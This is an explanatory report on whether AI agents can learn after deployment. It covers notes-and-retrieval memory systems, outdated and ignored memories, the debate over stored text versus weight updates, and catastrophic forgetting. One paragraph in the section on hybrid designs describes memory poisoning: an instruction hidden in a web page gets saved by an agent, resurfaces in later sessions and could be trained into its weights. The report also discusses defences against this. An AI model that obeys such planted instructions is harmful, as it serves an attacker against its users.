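Amodei's remark of August 2025 has no date attached, so nobody can score it.

The conclusion about computer use is based mainly on Patel's complaint in June 2026 that progress had been slow, and a lot can change in this field in six months. Cursor's work gives some support to his own forecast for 2026, which he made in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to O'Neill, Cursor evaluates an updated version of its programming model, Composer, every five hours and deploys it only if it has improved. In the AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, developers do something similar weekly and then daily during 2027, so Cursor is doing this earlier than in the scenario, though only for one narrow product.

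Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, didn't define "satisfying". The three researchers in Patel's September discussion did not think the problem was solved. They expected the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, and Zhang reports that they would count the problem as solved only once it reached an hour. In late November, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, AI may be taking over some of the work around editing. In a September sponsor's message, which is weaker evidence because it is advertising, Patel said that his team used an agent as a producer and that it matched his notes to the right moments in rough cuts.

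Patel's change of mind is more revealing than any of these scores. He argued in an essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that either models would soon learn on the job or AGI was not imminent. He still says that models lack basic learning abilities, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. He reasons that software can check much of AI research, as it can mathematics, so models may automate that research without learning as employees do. The automated researchers would then find the missing learning methods. As evidence that this has begun, he cites the evaluation organisation METR, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI.

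Kokotajlo had made almost the same argument in reply to Patel's first essay. He thought that learning on the job might seem like a breakthrough that would arrive in 2032, but that automated research would bring it forward by years. Patel has not said whether he has changed his own date of 2032, which is hard to reconcile with expert-level AI in every field by 2030. Others doubt that progress will be so fast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel (2026) introduces, Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that outstrips every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent.

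### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of this dispute is about what to call learning. The outlet Transformer defines it as a model updating its weights, and by that definition the prosaic route does not count as learning, however useful it becomes. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the outlet that a system would also have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones. Under Amodei's argument, anything that lets the system do the job is enough. With shared models such as Cursor's, it is also unclear whether the learner is the whole product or one customer's assistant.

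Other disagreements are factual. Sutskever's claim about generalization and Greenblatt's claim that the differences are shrinking are both measurable, as is the number of small updates a network can take before its older abilities suffer. The imitation argument depends on whether a frozen model can keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts for months, and success with office facts would not settle that.

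Patel's June 2025 essay also suggests a usable test of whether an AI video editor could, after six months, understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. If a model with frozen weights and good notes passed, Patel would have been wrong about what the job requires, even if Sutton still refused to call it learning.

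## How do notes, retrieval and agent software carry experience forward?

An AI video editor with frozen weights could pass Patel's test only if its software saved the right experience and retrieved it at the right moment. Nearly all designs for such software use a version of the same loop.

### The write-and-retrieve loop

For each new task, the harness and the model do the following:

1. Search the store for entries relevant to the task.
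2. Put those entries into the context window with the instructions and the task.
3. Run the frozen model, carry out the actions it chooses and collect the results.
4. Decide whether anything that happened is worth recording.
5. Write it down as an entry and index it so that a later search can find it.
6. Revise or delete older entries that the new one contradicts.

The next task then starts from the changed store.

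Most systems search by similarity. A small separate model turns each entry e into a vector and does the same for the query q, and the software ranks the entries by the angle between the vectors:

similarity(q, e) = q·e / (|q| |e|)

The score is high when two texts are about the same thing, whether or not the entry is true or current. "Harrow writes year, day, month" and "Harrow now writes year, month, day" would both match a question about Harrow's dates. A harness can also retrieve by rule, such as by looking up everything under the key "Harrow, date format" or loading a certain file at the start of every session. This is more predictable, but a key lookup finds an entry only if the software filed it under the right key.

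Researchers have focused mostly on storing and finding memory entries. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found less attention to correcting entries, deleting them and recovering from bad ones.

### What the main designs store

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential design, borrowed from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. It treated the context window as the fast memory and a database as the disk. When the window is about 70 per cent full, the harness inserts a warning, and the model can save anything important by calling a write function. When the window is full, the harness replaces about half of the messages with a summary. The original messages stay in the database, where the model can search for them.

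The summary step is an early form of compaction. The harness builds each summary from the previous one and the messages it has just removed, so a detail lasts only if every summary includes it. Packer and colleagues asked models about specific details from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 got 32.1 per cent right from a summary, and 92.5 per cent when it could search the full messages. This is good evidence that summaries lose details, but weaker evidence for paging, because the five sessions came to only about 3,000 tokens and would have fitted in GPT-4's 8,192-token window.

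MemGPT later became Letta's platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if a system of this kind moves too much into storage, the model may have no indication that a fact exists, and so never search for it.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) stores individual facts instead of whole messages. After each exchange, a language model reads the new messages, ten earlier ones and a running summary, and extracts facts that seem worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses to add the fact, update a memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. If Harrow changed its date format, the old format would stay in memory unless the model noticed the contradiction.

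Other designs store advice or procedures. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes two early examples, Reflexion and Voyager. In Reflexion, the model writes a criticism of its own failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Voyager, an agent that explores the game Minecraft, saves programs that worked and combines them into more complex ones. Memento-Skills keeps its skills as documents. The harness can run a program to check that it still works, but written advice is harder to test. The same paper warns that unchecked self-criticism can turn an accidental success into a permanent rule.

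*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that builds up a detailed playbook. It uses the same model in three roles. The Generator attempts the task, the Reflector works out what went right or wrong, and the Curator turns the lessons into short entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it proved helpful or harmful, so the system can change one entry without changing the rest.

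This prevents a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite all of its notes after each task. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it scored without notes.

ACE needs a way to tell whether an attempt worked. On AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out tasks in apps such as email, the system received feedback on whether its code ran. ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score there from 42.4 to 57.2 per cent without an answer key. On a financial labelling task with no such feedback, updating the playbook during the test lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. Under the same conditions, however, accuracy on a financial formula task rose from 67.5 to 78.5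 per cent.

Commercial assistants use the same loop. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would draw on past conversations as well as a list of saved facts that users can view and delete. Anthropic's Claude Code loads a user-editable file of standing instructions at the start of each session.

### When a stored fact goes out of date

Suppose Harrow switches to the international date standard in June. If the assistant only adds notes, its store will then contain both the old rule and the new one, and a search for Harrow's date format may return either or both.

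Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested how much damage this can do. They simulated an agent that chose tools for 160 tasks in four phases of 40, and in the third phase the tool that had been right became wrong. They compared no memory, a memory that keeps every entry, and their own method, TEPA, which stops using outdated entries. They ran similar tests with real files, changing user preferences and factual questions. The first three rows below give the success rate after the reversal, and the last gives the share of correct answers.

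| Test | Keeps every entry | No memory | Removes outdated entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools, simulated | 0.210 | 0.309 | 0.950 |
| Choosing tools, real files | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.950 |
| User preferences | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Factual questions | 0.583 | Not reported | 0.890 |

TEPA files each entry under a key, such as a type of task, and counts how often later results support or contradict it. It then estimates how reliable the entry is:

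reliability = (supports + 1) / (supports + contradictions + 2)

An entry leaves active memory when this value falls below 0.3. An entry with 10 supports would need 25 contradictions to fall that low, so a second test removes an entry sooner if it has succeeded in fewer than 34 per cent of its recent uses. Removed entries go into an archive, where people can still inspect them. A score of 0.950 means about two errors in 40 tasks, and most of the errors came just after the reversal.

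A simpler method, replacing an old entry with the newest one, also scored 0.210 in the simulation. It recorded only successes, so the old tool stayed in memory until the agent happened to succeed with another. It did exactly as well as TEPA on the factual questions, where the new facts arrived directly.

A fixed program made the choices in the first three tests, so they do not show how often a language model would follow an outdated note. Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when keeping everything is worse than having no memory:

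ξη > b

Here ξ is the chance that the search returns the outdated entry, η is the chance that the model follows it, and b is the benefit from entries that are still correct.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some idea of η. It tested two of Alibaba's open models on 74 questions, always with the current fact in the context window. When an outdated version of the fact replaced an unrelated memory, Qwen2.5 went from 74 correct answers to 33, and the newer Qwen3 from 74 to 65. Every wrong answer was the outdated one, even though the prompt made clear which fact was newer. That puts η at about 55 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 12 per cent for Qwen3, so better models may solve part of this problem by themselves.

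How much harm an outdated note does depends on the task. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on navigating a space with lethal squares. With an outdated memory of the space, the model succeeded in 14.4 per cent of trials and died in 74.4 per cent. With no memory, it succeeded in 28.8 per cent and died in 28.0 per cent. Filtering out the outdated entries before the model read them raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points, but this required knowing in advance which entries were outdated.

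Timestamps only partly solve the problem of outdated facts. *StaleBench* (2026) found that accurate timestamps usually bring the current fact to the top of the search results, but not for the facts that change most often. Older versions also remain further down the list. When the prompt did not show the dates, two systems that returned the same top result for every query still led to answers that scored at least 29.5 points apart.

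Correcting the fact may not be enough either. Suppose the assistant used Harrow's old rule to work out that a payment was due on 4 October, and saved that date too. Correcting the rule would leave the wrong date in the store. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), models answered 90.7 per cent of questions correctly when the system had corrected a fact but kept an outdated conclusion drawn from it. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6 per cent.

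Deleting too much, however, can make agents repeat actions that have already failed. *AMBER* (2026) studied web agents that rewrite their memory at every step. Only 25.6 per cent of them still had an error message in memory after two steps, and 0.8 per cent after five. After a website rejected an action, these agents retried it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory. Although an old date format is misleading once the format has changed, a record of a failure can stay useful, so moving outdated entries to an archive, as TEPA does, is safer than erasing them.

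TEPA also depends on filing entries correctly. When the researchers corrupted 20 per cent of the keys, its score in the simulation fell from 0.950 to 0.777. TEPA did not help with questions that require combining several facts, where it scored 0.040 and a memory that kept everything scored 0.080.

### Lessons that agents ignore

An agent can also find the right lesson and not use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by damaging agents' memories and checking whether their performance changed. They shuffled the steps in raw histories of past attempts, emptied the histories or swapped in ones from unrelated tasks. They also corrupted condensed lessons, which state general advice, replaced them with irrelevant ones or filled the space with meaningless symbols.

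Damaging the histories often lowered performance sharply, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. On a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, a system using Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4 per cent of the time. Its success rate fell to 47.8 per cent with irrelevant histories, but only to 77.6 per cent with symbols in place of the lessons. Shuffling the histories that GPT-5.2 had collected lowered its success rate on the same tasks from 75.4 to 47.0 per cent. Larger models did better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons.

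The test with symbols is more convincing than the one with corrupted lessons because a row of dollar signs contains no advice, whereas corruption replaced only some words and a model could often still work out the advice. Changing the lessons may have had little effect because much of the advice was not worth following. One typical lesson was to look up an exact name when search results were ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. On questions that models could largely answer from their pretraining, even damaging the raw histories had little effect.

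However, agents may still be using their lessons when the average stays steady, because lessons could help on some tasks and hurt on others. Zhao and colleagues found cases where an agent failed only because it had lessons. One agent had to find Anker chargers on a shopping site. It typed the search but did not submit it, and saw unrelated products. It then followed a stored lesson about missing results and told the user there were no Anker chargers. Without the lessons, it pressed Enter and found several.

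Some of these cases are less reliable because a language model judged the outcomes. For a question about an order cancelled in 2022, the judge accepted an answer about an order that another example in the paper dates to May 2023. But the researchers also measured how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models, and the lessons consistently had little influence. This supports their view that agents mostly ignore the lessons.

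Zhao and colleagues recommend making lessons more specific and having the agent retrieve them only when it needs them, but they tested neither remedy. The closest measurement compares ACE, whose playbook keeps details and working code, with Dynamic Cheatsheet. When both systems learned during the test, ACE averaged 56.1 per cent on AppWorld and Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 51.9 per cent. The more detailed entries may account for only part of the gain, because the two systems differ in several other ways.

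### A repair rule in the wrong programs

The third failure happens when an agent follows a stored lesson on the wrong task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) followed a coding agent through 12 rounds of repairing programs. The agent had one skill, a 360-character instruction that the harness added to every task.

In the first round, the agent got four programs with boundary errors, such as mistakes about whether a range includes its endpoints. The model tried to repair them, then read the errors and revised its skill. In one run, the new skill ended with the rule "count values where low ≤ x ≤ high". The harness tested both skills on four more boundary programs and stored the new one because it did better.

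The next round covered rotation, and later rounds covered problems such as ordering and tie-breaking. The harness added the boundary rule to all of them. Over eight runs, the first new skill raised the average score on boundary programs by 0.398, but lowered it by 0.461 on the worst-affected type of program and by 0.117 to 0.234 on three others. The average over all nine types fell in six of the runs. The agent never recovered, because every revision it proposed in later rounds failed the harness's test.

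That test had worked as intended in the first round, since all eight new skills were safe on boundary programs. But the agent had not yet seen any other type of program, so the harness could test the skills only on boundary programs.

Cheng and colleagues remedied this by filing each skill under its type of program and using the original instruction everywhere else. With the same eight skills, the average score over the whole sequence rose from 0.713 to 0.816, compared with 0.775 for an agent that never changed its skill. In 27 further runs with the types in random order, agents that filed skills by type scored 0.848, those with a single shared skill scored 0.785, and those that did not learn scored 0.793. The agents that filed by type stored 63 skills, none of which lowered the next score.

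The harness had the type of every program, which a real assistant often would not have. When the system had to infer the type, the average fell from 0.848 to 0.810. Using the wrong skill was also worse than using none. On a final set of programs, the agents scored 0.862 with the right skill, 0.764 with the original instruction and 0.686 with a skill for another type of program.

GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model on these tasks, scored 0.914 with filing by type and 0.909 with no learning, a difference too small to count as a gain. It had less to learn, and it also failed to produce a usable skill in 417 of 972 attempts, usually because it reached its output limit.

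An irrelevant rule seems to do much less harm when the agent also sees the right one. Agents that saw all their stored skills, labelled by type, scored only 0.028 lower than when they saw the right one alone. Much of the harm in the original runs may therefore have come from replacing the old instruction.

Filing skills by program type also made it less risky to store new ones. A more lenient test, which accepted 287 skills instead of 63, raised the average score from 0.848 to 0.884, although 11 of the skills lowered the next score. With a single shared skill, the same lenient test lowered the average from 0.785 to 0.744, because every bad skill affected every type of program.

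## Is stored text memory, or only a memo?

A model that reads notes stored by a harness has the same weights after a thousand tasks as it had before the first, however well the notes are organized. Xu and colleagues therefore call stored text a memo and say that treating it as memory is a "category error". Part of their argument is true by definition, since their condition θₜ = θ₀ just means that the weights have stayed the same. Their more interesting claim is that such an agent can accumulate notes indefinitely without ever becoming an expert.

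### Stored cases and internalised rules

The claim rests on a distinction from psychology. People can handle a new case by comparing it with similar cases they remember, or by applying a rule that no longer depends on any particular case. In a 1981 experiment, physics novices sorted problems by surface features, such as whether they involved an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by principles such as the conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues conclude that experts have reorganised what they know, and that an agent with frozen weights cannot do this. Its notes help only if it looks them up and the new situation resembles an old one.

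But stored text can also contain rules. The note "Harrow: year, day, month" covers every date Harrow writes, including dates the assistant has never seen. A frozen model that can work out such a rule, write it down and apply it later is doing more than comparing cases. Xu and colleagues' theorem does not cover this possibility, because the store it describes contains only solved examples.

### How many examples each learner needs

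Suppose there are 20 drugs and an agent has to predict how each pair interacts. Twenty drugs make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The agent has stored the answers for n of them and gets those right every time. For any other pair, it retrieves some solved examples, and the frozen model reasons from them as well as it can. The key assumption is that its accuracy on these unseen pairs never exceeds a ceiling ᾱ, which is below 1. If N is the total number of pairs, then

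accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N)ᾱ

To reach a target accuracy T, the agent therefore needs

n ≥ N(T − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)

With ᾱ = 0.6 and a target of 0.9, the agent must store 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 of the 190 answers. Since 0.75 × 190 = 142.5, it needs at least 143. With 40 drugs there are 780 pairs, and it must store 585 answers. The number of answers it must store grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs.

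For a learner that changes its weights, Xu and colleagues use a standard result from statistical learning theory. It assumes that the true rule belongs to a known family of rules. The family's complexity, d, is roughly the largest number of examples that its rules could fit whatever the answers happened to be. To get the error rate down to δ, with at most a probability β of failing, a suitable learner needs a number of examples proportional to at most

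(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ

This formula does not include the number of drugs, so if d stays the same, the learner needs no more examples for 40 drugs than for 20. The formula also leaves out a constant, so it does not give a number to compare with 143.

Xu and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. The rule is to multiply two numbers, add a secret constant c, and take the remainder after dividing by a prime number. However large the prime is, the learner needs only one example to work out c and solve every other pair. If the prime is 101 and the learner sees that 7 and 9 give 70, then c must be 7, because 7 × 9 = 63. For 12 and 15, the learner then gets 180 + 7 = 187, which leaves a remainder of 86.

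### Where the theorem stops

A frozen model could do the same subtraction in its context window and save "c = 7" as a note. Xu and colleagues reply that frozen models are bad at this kind of arithmetic when the prime is large, but an agent that can run code could do it easily.

The bound depends heavily on ᾱ. For a target of 0.9, an agent with ᾱ = 0.8 needs 95 stored answers, and one with ᾱ = 0.88 needs 32. An agent with ᾱ = 0.9 needs none, because it can work out enough of the unseen answers from context.

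The paper's main text claims that no increase in context size or retrieval quality can overcome the gap. Its appendix qualifies this, describing the result as "conditional on measured contextual accuracy". The appendix also corrects an earlier attempt to prove that ᾱ must be below 1. That proof showed only that a model may fail to identify the exact rule, but a slightly wrong rule can still give nearly all the right answers. The ceiling must therefore be measured for each model and task.

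Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee expertise either. The theorem also favours the learner that changes its weights, because it assumes that this learner searches the right small family of rules. A network with billions of weights can represent a far larger family, and the theorem doesn't show that fine-tuning would find the right rule from a few examples. Xu and colleagues themselves cite research in which 90 per cent of the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning added nothing to a model's knowledge.

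Xu and colleagues cite some experiments in their favour. In one, agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them externally, especially on unfamiliar types of question. But they report no test on frontier models that gives both methods the same amount of computation, so ᾱ for the best current systems is unknown. They expect it to be lowest for rules that were missing from pretraining, such as a company's private conventions or new clinical protocols. Somebody has already written down many of these rules, so an agent could simply store them.

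### Otto's notebook

Another reply to Xu and colleagues is that the learner is the system built around the model. That system changes while the model stays the same, and it is what people use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, notes that many of the largest gains in reliability come without any change to the base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the external storage in a harness to a notebook, an analogy borrowed from a famous argument in philosophy.

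*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. They reject the alternative explanation, that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, as "one step too many".

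They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but has 51st Street written in his notebook. Because the two men walk to different streets, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the twins have different beliefs. Two copies of one frozen model with different notes about Harrow would be in the same position.

Clark and Chalmers list the features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

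- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time.

They are less sure that the last of these is necessary.

One objection is that real thinking uses only what a person can take anywhere, and a notebook is easy to lose. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this, but reply that brains can also fail, through injury or drink, and that what matters is whether the information is generally there when needed. A more serious objection, from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, is that a thing can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. An accountant may use a calculator for every invoice, but that doesn't mean the calculator does any accounting. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, concede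 that no measurement of speed or reliability can answer this. They claim only that a fast store can play the same role in an agent as its context window.

Many agents' stores would not count as memory even by Clark and Chalmers's own criteria. Khan and Lipizzi gave GPT-5-class models a trip to plan and a context window too small to hold five important facts. The models recalled none of the five without a store, and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with one. Every fact they missed was in the store. The agents had saved up to 17 items but searched only once per run, for at most eight results, whereas Otto checks his notebook constantly. Software can enforce this habit by consulting the store before every action. *The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a transformer with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system and not just a transformer with a tool, provided the model actually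 uses the store, even when it seems to know the answer already.

Automatic trust is also a mixed blessing for an agent whose notes may be out of date.

The notebook argument is a good reason to say that an assistant with reliable notes remembers Harrow's date format. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about expertise, because where a learner keeps information is a separate question from whether it has picked up the general pattern. Otto could fill his notebook with addresses and never notice that Manhattan's streets are numbered in order, and Inga could memorize the same addresses without noticing it either.

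### Fast and slow learning in the brain

Xu and colleagues want agents to keep using notes but also to have a second kind of memory. They take the idea from complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995.

The theory is partly a response to catastrophic forgetting. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* explains that a network would lose some of its old words if it learned a single new one quickly. Yet people can learn some things about a new word quickly without forgetting the words they already know.

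According to the theory, they manage this because the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores each experience quickly and gives even similar experiences separate codes, so that the memories don't interfere with each other. The neocortex learns slowly, using overlapping codes that capture what many experiences have in common. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays experiences in a mixed order, and the neocortex changes a little each time. An accountant's hippocampus might store Monday's remark about Harrow, while her neocortex gradually learns from many such clients that foreign dates need checking.

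Parts of this theory have decent evidence behind them. When rats rest, cells that track their location repeat earlier patterns of activity at high speed, which *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* counts as support for the theory. Damage to the hippocampus also tends to spare older memories more than recent ones. But *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there isn't enough evidence for two systems that learn at different speeds. Experiments on rats suggest that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what the animal already knows, according to *Decoding the Formation of New Semantics*. People can also pick up general patterns within minutes, and *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites studies linking this to the hippocampus, which the theory says handles individual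 episodes.

If brains can sometimes extract a pattern without a long period of consolidation, a model that infers a rule from its context window is more like a brain than Xu and colleagues suggest.

In Xu and colleagues' hybrid design, the agent works from its notes as usual while a background process selects useful experiences and trains them into the model's weights. They say that no deployed system does this, although Cursor's completion model, which trains on its users' feedback, comes close. They regard it as an open problem how to choose the experiences, when to train, and how to check that the model has learned a general rule and not just memorised the examples.

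The design also has to deal with malicious notes. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the agent saves it, the instruction can return in every later session. Training on that note would put the attack into the weights. Xu and colleagues would record where each experience came from, keep old versions of the weights, and block any update that worsens performance. They consider weights easier to clean up than an ever-growing store, because a developer can restore an earlier version. That is true, but restoring it also discards everything the model has learned since.

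### What happens when the notes are withheld

Whether or not an agent's notes count as memory, researchers can find out where its experience is stored by removing the notes. If the agent's weights are frozen, its performance must return to its original level. If training has moved the experience into the weights, some of the improvement will remain.

Clark and Chalmers would accept this test without changing their view, because they expect a system to get worse when it loses its external part, just as a person would after losing part of the brain. The test is still useful to anyone who wants to delete the notes or move the model to other software.

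Two recent studies used the test and got very different results. Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, had a model guide a simulated robot arm to a cube, using notes made up of lessons and images from its earlier attempts. Tu then trained copies of the model on the attempts made with those notes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, trained a smaller model on demonstrations from a stronger one and tested it on tasks that included household tasks in a text simulation. The table gives success rates in per cent.

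| Weights and notes | Robot arm (Tu) | Household tasks (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, no notes | 22 | 57.0 |
| Original weights, with notes | 48 | 82.1 |
| Trained weights, no notes | 15 to 26 | 85.1 |
| Trained weights, with notes | 49 to 55 | 90.3 |

The first row is only a rough baseline, because Tu used different starting positions for it and Yang and colleagues used a different style of agent. In the last row, Yang and colleagues' system used notes only for skills that still needed them.

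For the robot arm, nearly all the benefit came from the notes. Tu's explanation is that training taught every copy the same average correction, while the notes let the model adjust its aim to the situation. If so, this is nearly the reverse of the memo argument, since the weights held a fixed correction and the stored text supported the flexible behaviour. But Tu used one round of training and a small set of added weights. The main comparison, between copies trained with and without the text of the lessons, had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the ten-point difference it was designed to find. On a harder version of the task, the notes gave a six-point advantage, which could have been due to chance.

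On the household tasks, the trained model did better without notes than the original model did with them, and the trained model with notes did best. This is good evidence that a model can learn from experience through training, and it also supports keeping some notes.

Yang and colleagues turned the test into a rule for when an agent can retire its notes. For each skill, they compare the trained model without notes to the original model with them, on examples held back from training. The agent retires a skill's notes only if the trained model does about as well and gets more than half the examples right. On a set of questions that require combining facts, three of five skills passed, and the agent retired 331 of its 600 records. It then scored 70.9 on new questions, measured by overlap with the correct answers, compared with 71.1 when it kept every record. When it retired nearly all the records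 straight after training, without testing the skills, it scored 66.8.

A model that performs well without notes may have memorised the answers rather than learned a general rule. Xu and colleagues propose a separate test for rule learning. An agent would work with a set of concepts one at a time over many sessions, then answer questions that combine them in new ways. They predict that its accuracy on the combinations will rise with experience only if its weights change. They would be wrong if an agent with frozen weights kept improving. The test would be fairest if the agent could write down rules as well as cases.

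Poor performance without notes can be misleading too. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) trained a model on a series of skills and tested it without written guidance. Its performance on earlier skills could collapse within a few steps of training on the next. The paper attributes much of this to the model failing to access skills that its weights still contain.

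## Can experience be written into a deployed model's weights?

Developers write information into a model's weights whenever they train it. Doing this after release is harder, because experience arrives in small amounts over a long time and each update can damage what the model learned earlier. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this damage in 1989, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They trained a small network on 17 additions involving the number one, such as 1 + 4, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on 17 additions involving the number two. After one pass through the new set, the network got many of the old sums wrong.

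### Why training on one task damages another

A model with two weights is enough to show what happens. Suppose it has to decide how to read a date, where a score of +1 means year, month, day and −1 means year, day, month. Input x₁ is 1 whenever there is a date to read, and x₂ is 1 only if the client is Harrow:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Training on other clients has set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0, so every date scores +1. The developer now trains the model on Harrow's dates alone, for which the right score is −1. The model gives +1, so the error is 2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input:

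change in wᵢ = −η × error × xᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, say 0.25. Both inputs are 1 for a Harrow date, so both weights fall by 0.5. Harrow's score drops to 0, which is closer to −1. But the score for every other client also drops, from 1 to 0.5, although none of their dates appeared in the training. Further steps take the weights to 0 and −1. The model then reads Harrow's dates correctly but gives every other client's dates a score of 0, which doesn't indicate how to read them.

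Weights of 1 and −2 would have handled both groups. The model had room for both rules, but nothing in Harrow's data indicated that w₁ mattered to anyone else. In this model, one step of training on a new example changes the score of an old example by

−η × error × (x_new · x_old)

The damage therefore depends on how much the two examples overlap. Large networks use the same weights for many purposes, which helps them generalise but also means that new training can damage old abilities.

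The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. In the toy model, alternating between Harrow and the other clients would take the weights to 1 and −2. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a Mistral model's accuracy on an older task fell from 100 to 5.43 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on a new one. With replay it fell only to 97.83 per cent, and the model did slightly better on the new task than it had without replay. Replay worked less well on separate questions that demanded a strict form of answer. On those, accuracy on the older task fell to 73.96 per cent with replay and 3.65 per cent without it.

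But replay needs the old data. The survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that suppliers usually release a model's weights without its training data, and that privacy concerns can prevent an operator from storing what users send.

### How much do current training methods forget?

Models forget much less than the Mistral example suggests, at least when professionals run the training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with the versions they were trained from. The training ranged from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

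They checked each question separately, because the average score stays the same if a model forgets 15 answers out of 100 and gains 15 others. They also corrected for guessing, since a lucky guess that later turns into a wrong one looks like forgetting. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent, such guesses should account for about 2 percentage points of the apparent forgetting.

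Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. The models forgot the most about culture, but often improved at mathematics and logic. Training on narrow data caused more forgetting, and the OpenCodeReasoner models, which specialise in programming, showed consistently high forgetting. But some of this apparent forgetting was a change in how the models answered. A few gave a number where the test required a letter, or put the answer inside Python code, so they may still have known the answer.

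These results are more reassuring about model releases than about learning during deployment. Specialists chose large and often varied datasets for most of these models, and a developer can discard a training run that goes badly. An assistant that trains on one accountant's corrections would have none of these advantages.

Facts are also harder to add than skills. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three models on 9,171 recently revised Wikipedia articles connected with 100 people and places, and tested them after every pass through the articles. The models got better at predicting the text with every pass, but their knowledge rose and fell. Recall of facts in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo rose from about 41 to 49 per cent by the second pass, then lost much of that gain over the next few. When they trained the smallest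 model for 100 passes on a cleaner set of articles, its recall peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed.

The table shows how many of the 100 people and places each model knew well, meaning an average recall of at least 60 per cent over ten questions. The last column gives the result when software searched all the articles and put what it found into the context window.

| Model | Before training | Best point during training | With retrieval |
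|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion | 17 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36 | 43 | 51 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 12 | 23 | 39 |

Both Llama models scored higher with retrieval than with training, even though the training column shows the best of many checkpoints, which an operator could not have identified from the training loss. OLMo is an exception, perhaps because its search results contained too much irrelevant text. When the software supplied only the right article, OLMo scored 42.

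Mousavi and colleagues also found that the models' general abilities declined from the first training pass. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the decline, but also most of the learning. The models were small and trained on plain articles, so frontier models with better-prepared data may do considerably better.

### Seven methods and what they protect

| Method | What changes | What the model learns from | What protects old abilities |
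|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters | Small matrices added to frozen layers | Text, demonstrations or rewards | The original weights remain intact |
| Direct editing | One or a few layers | A single stated fact | The edit avoids patterns that common facts use |
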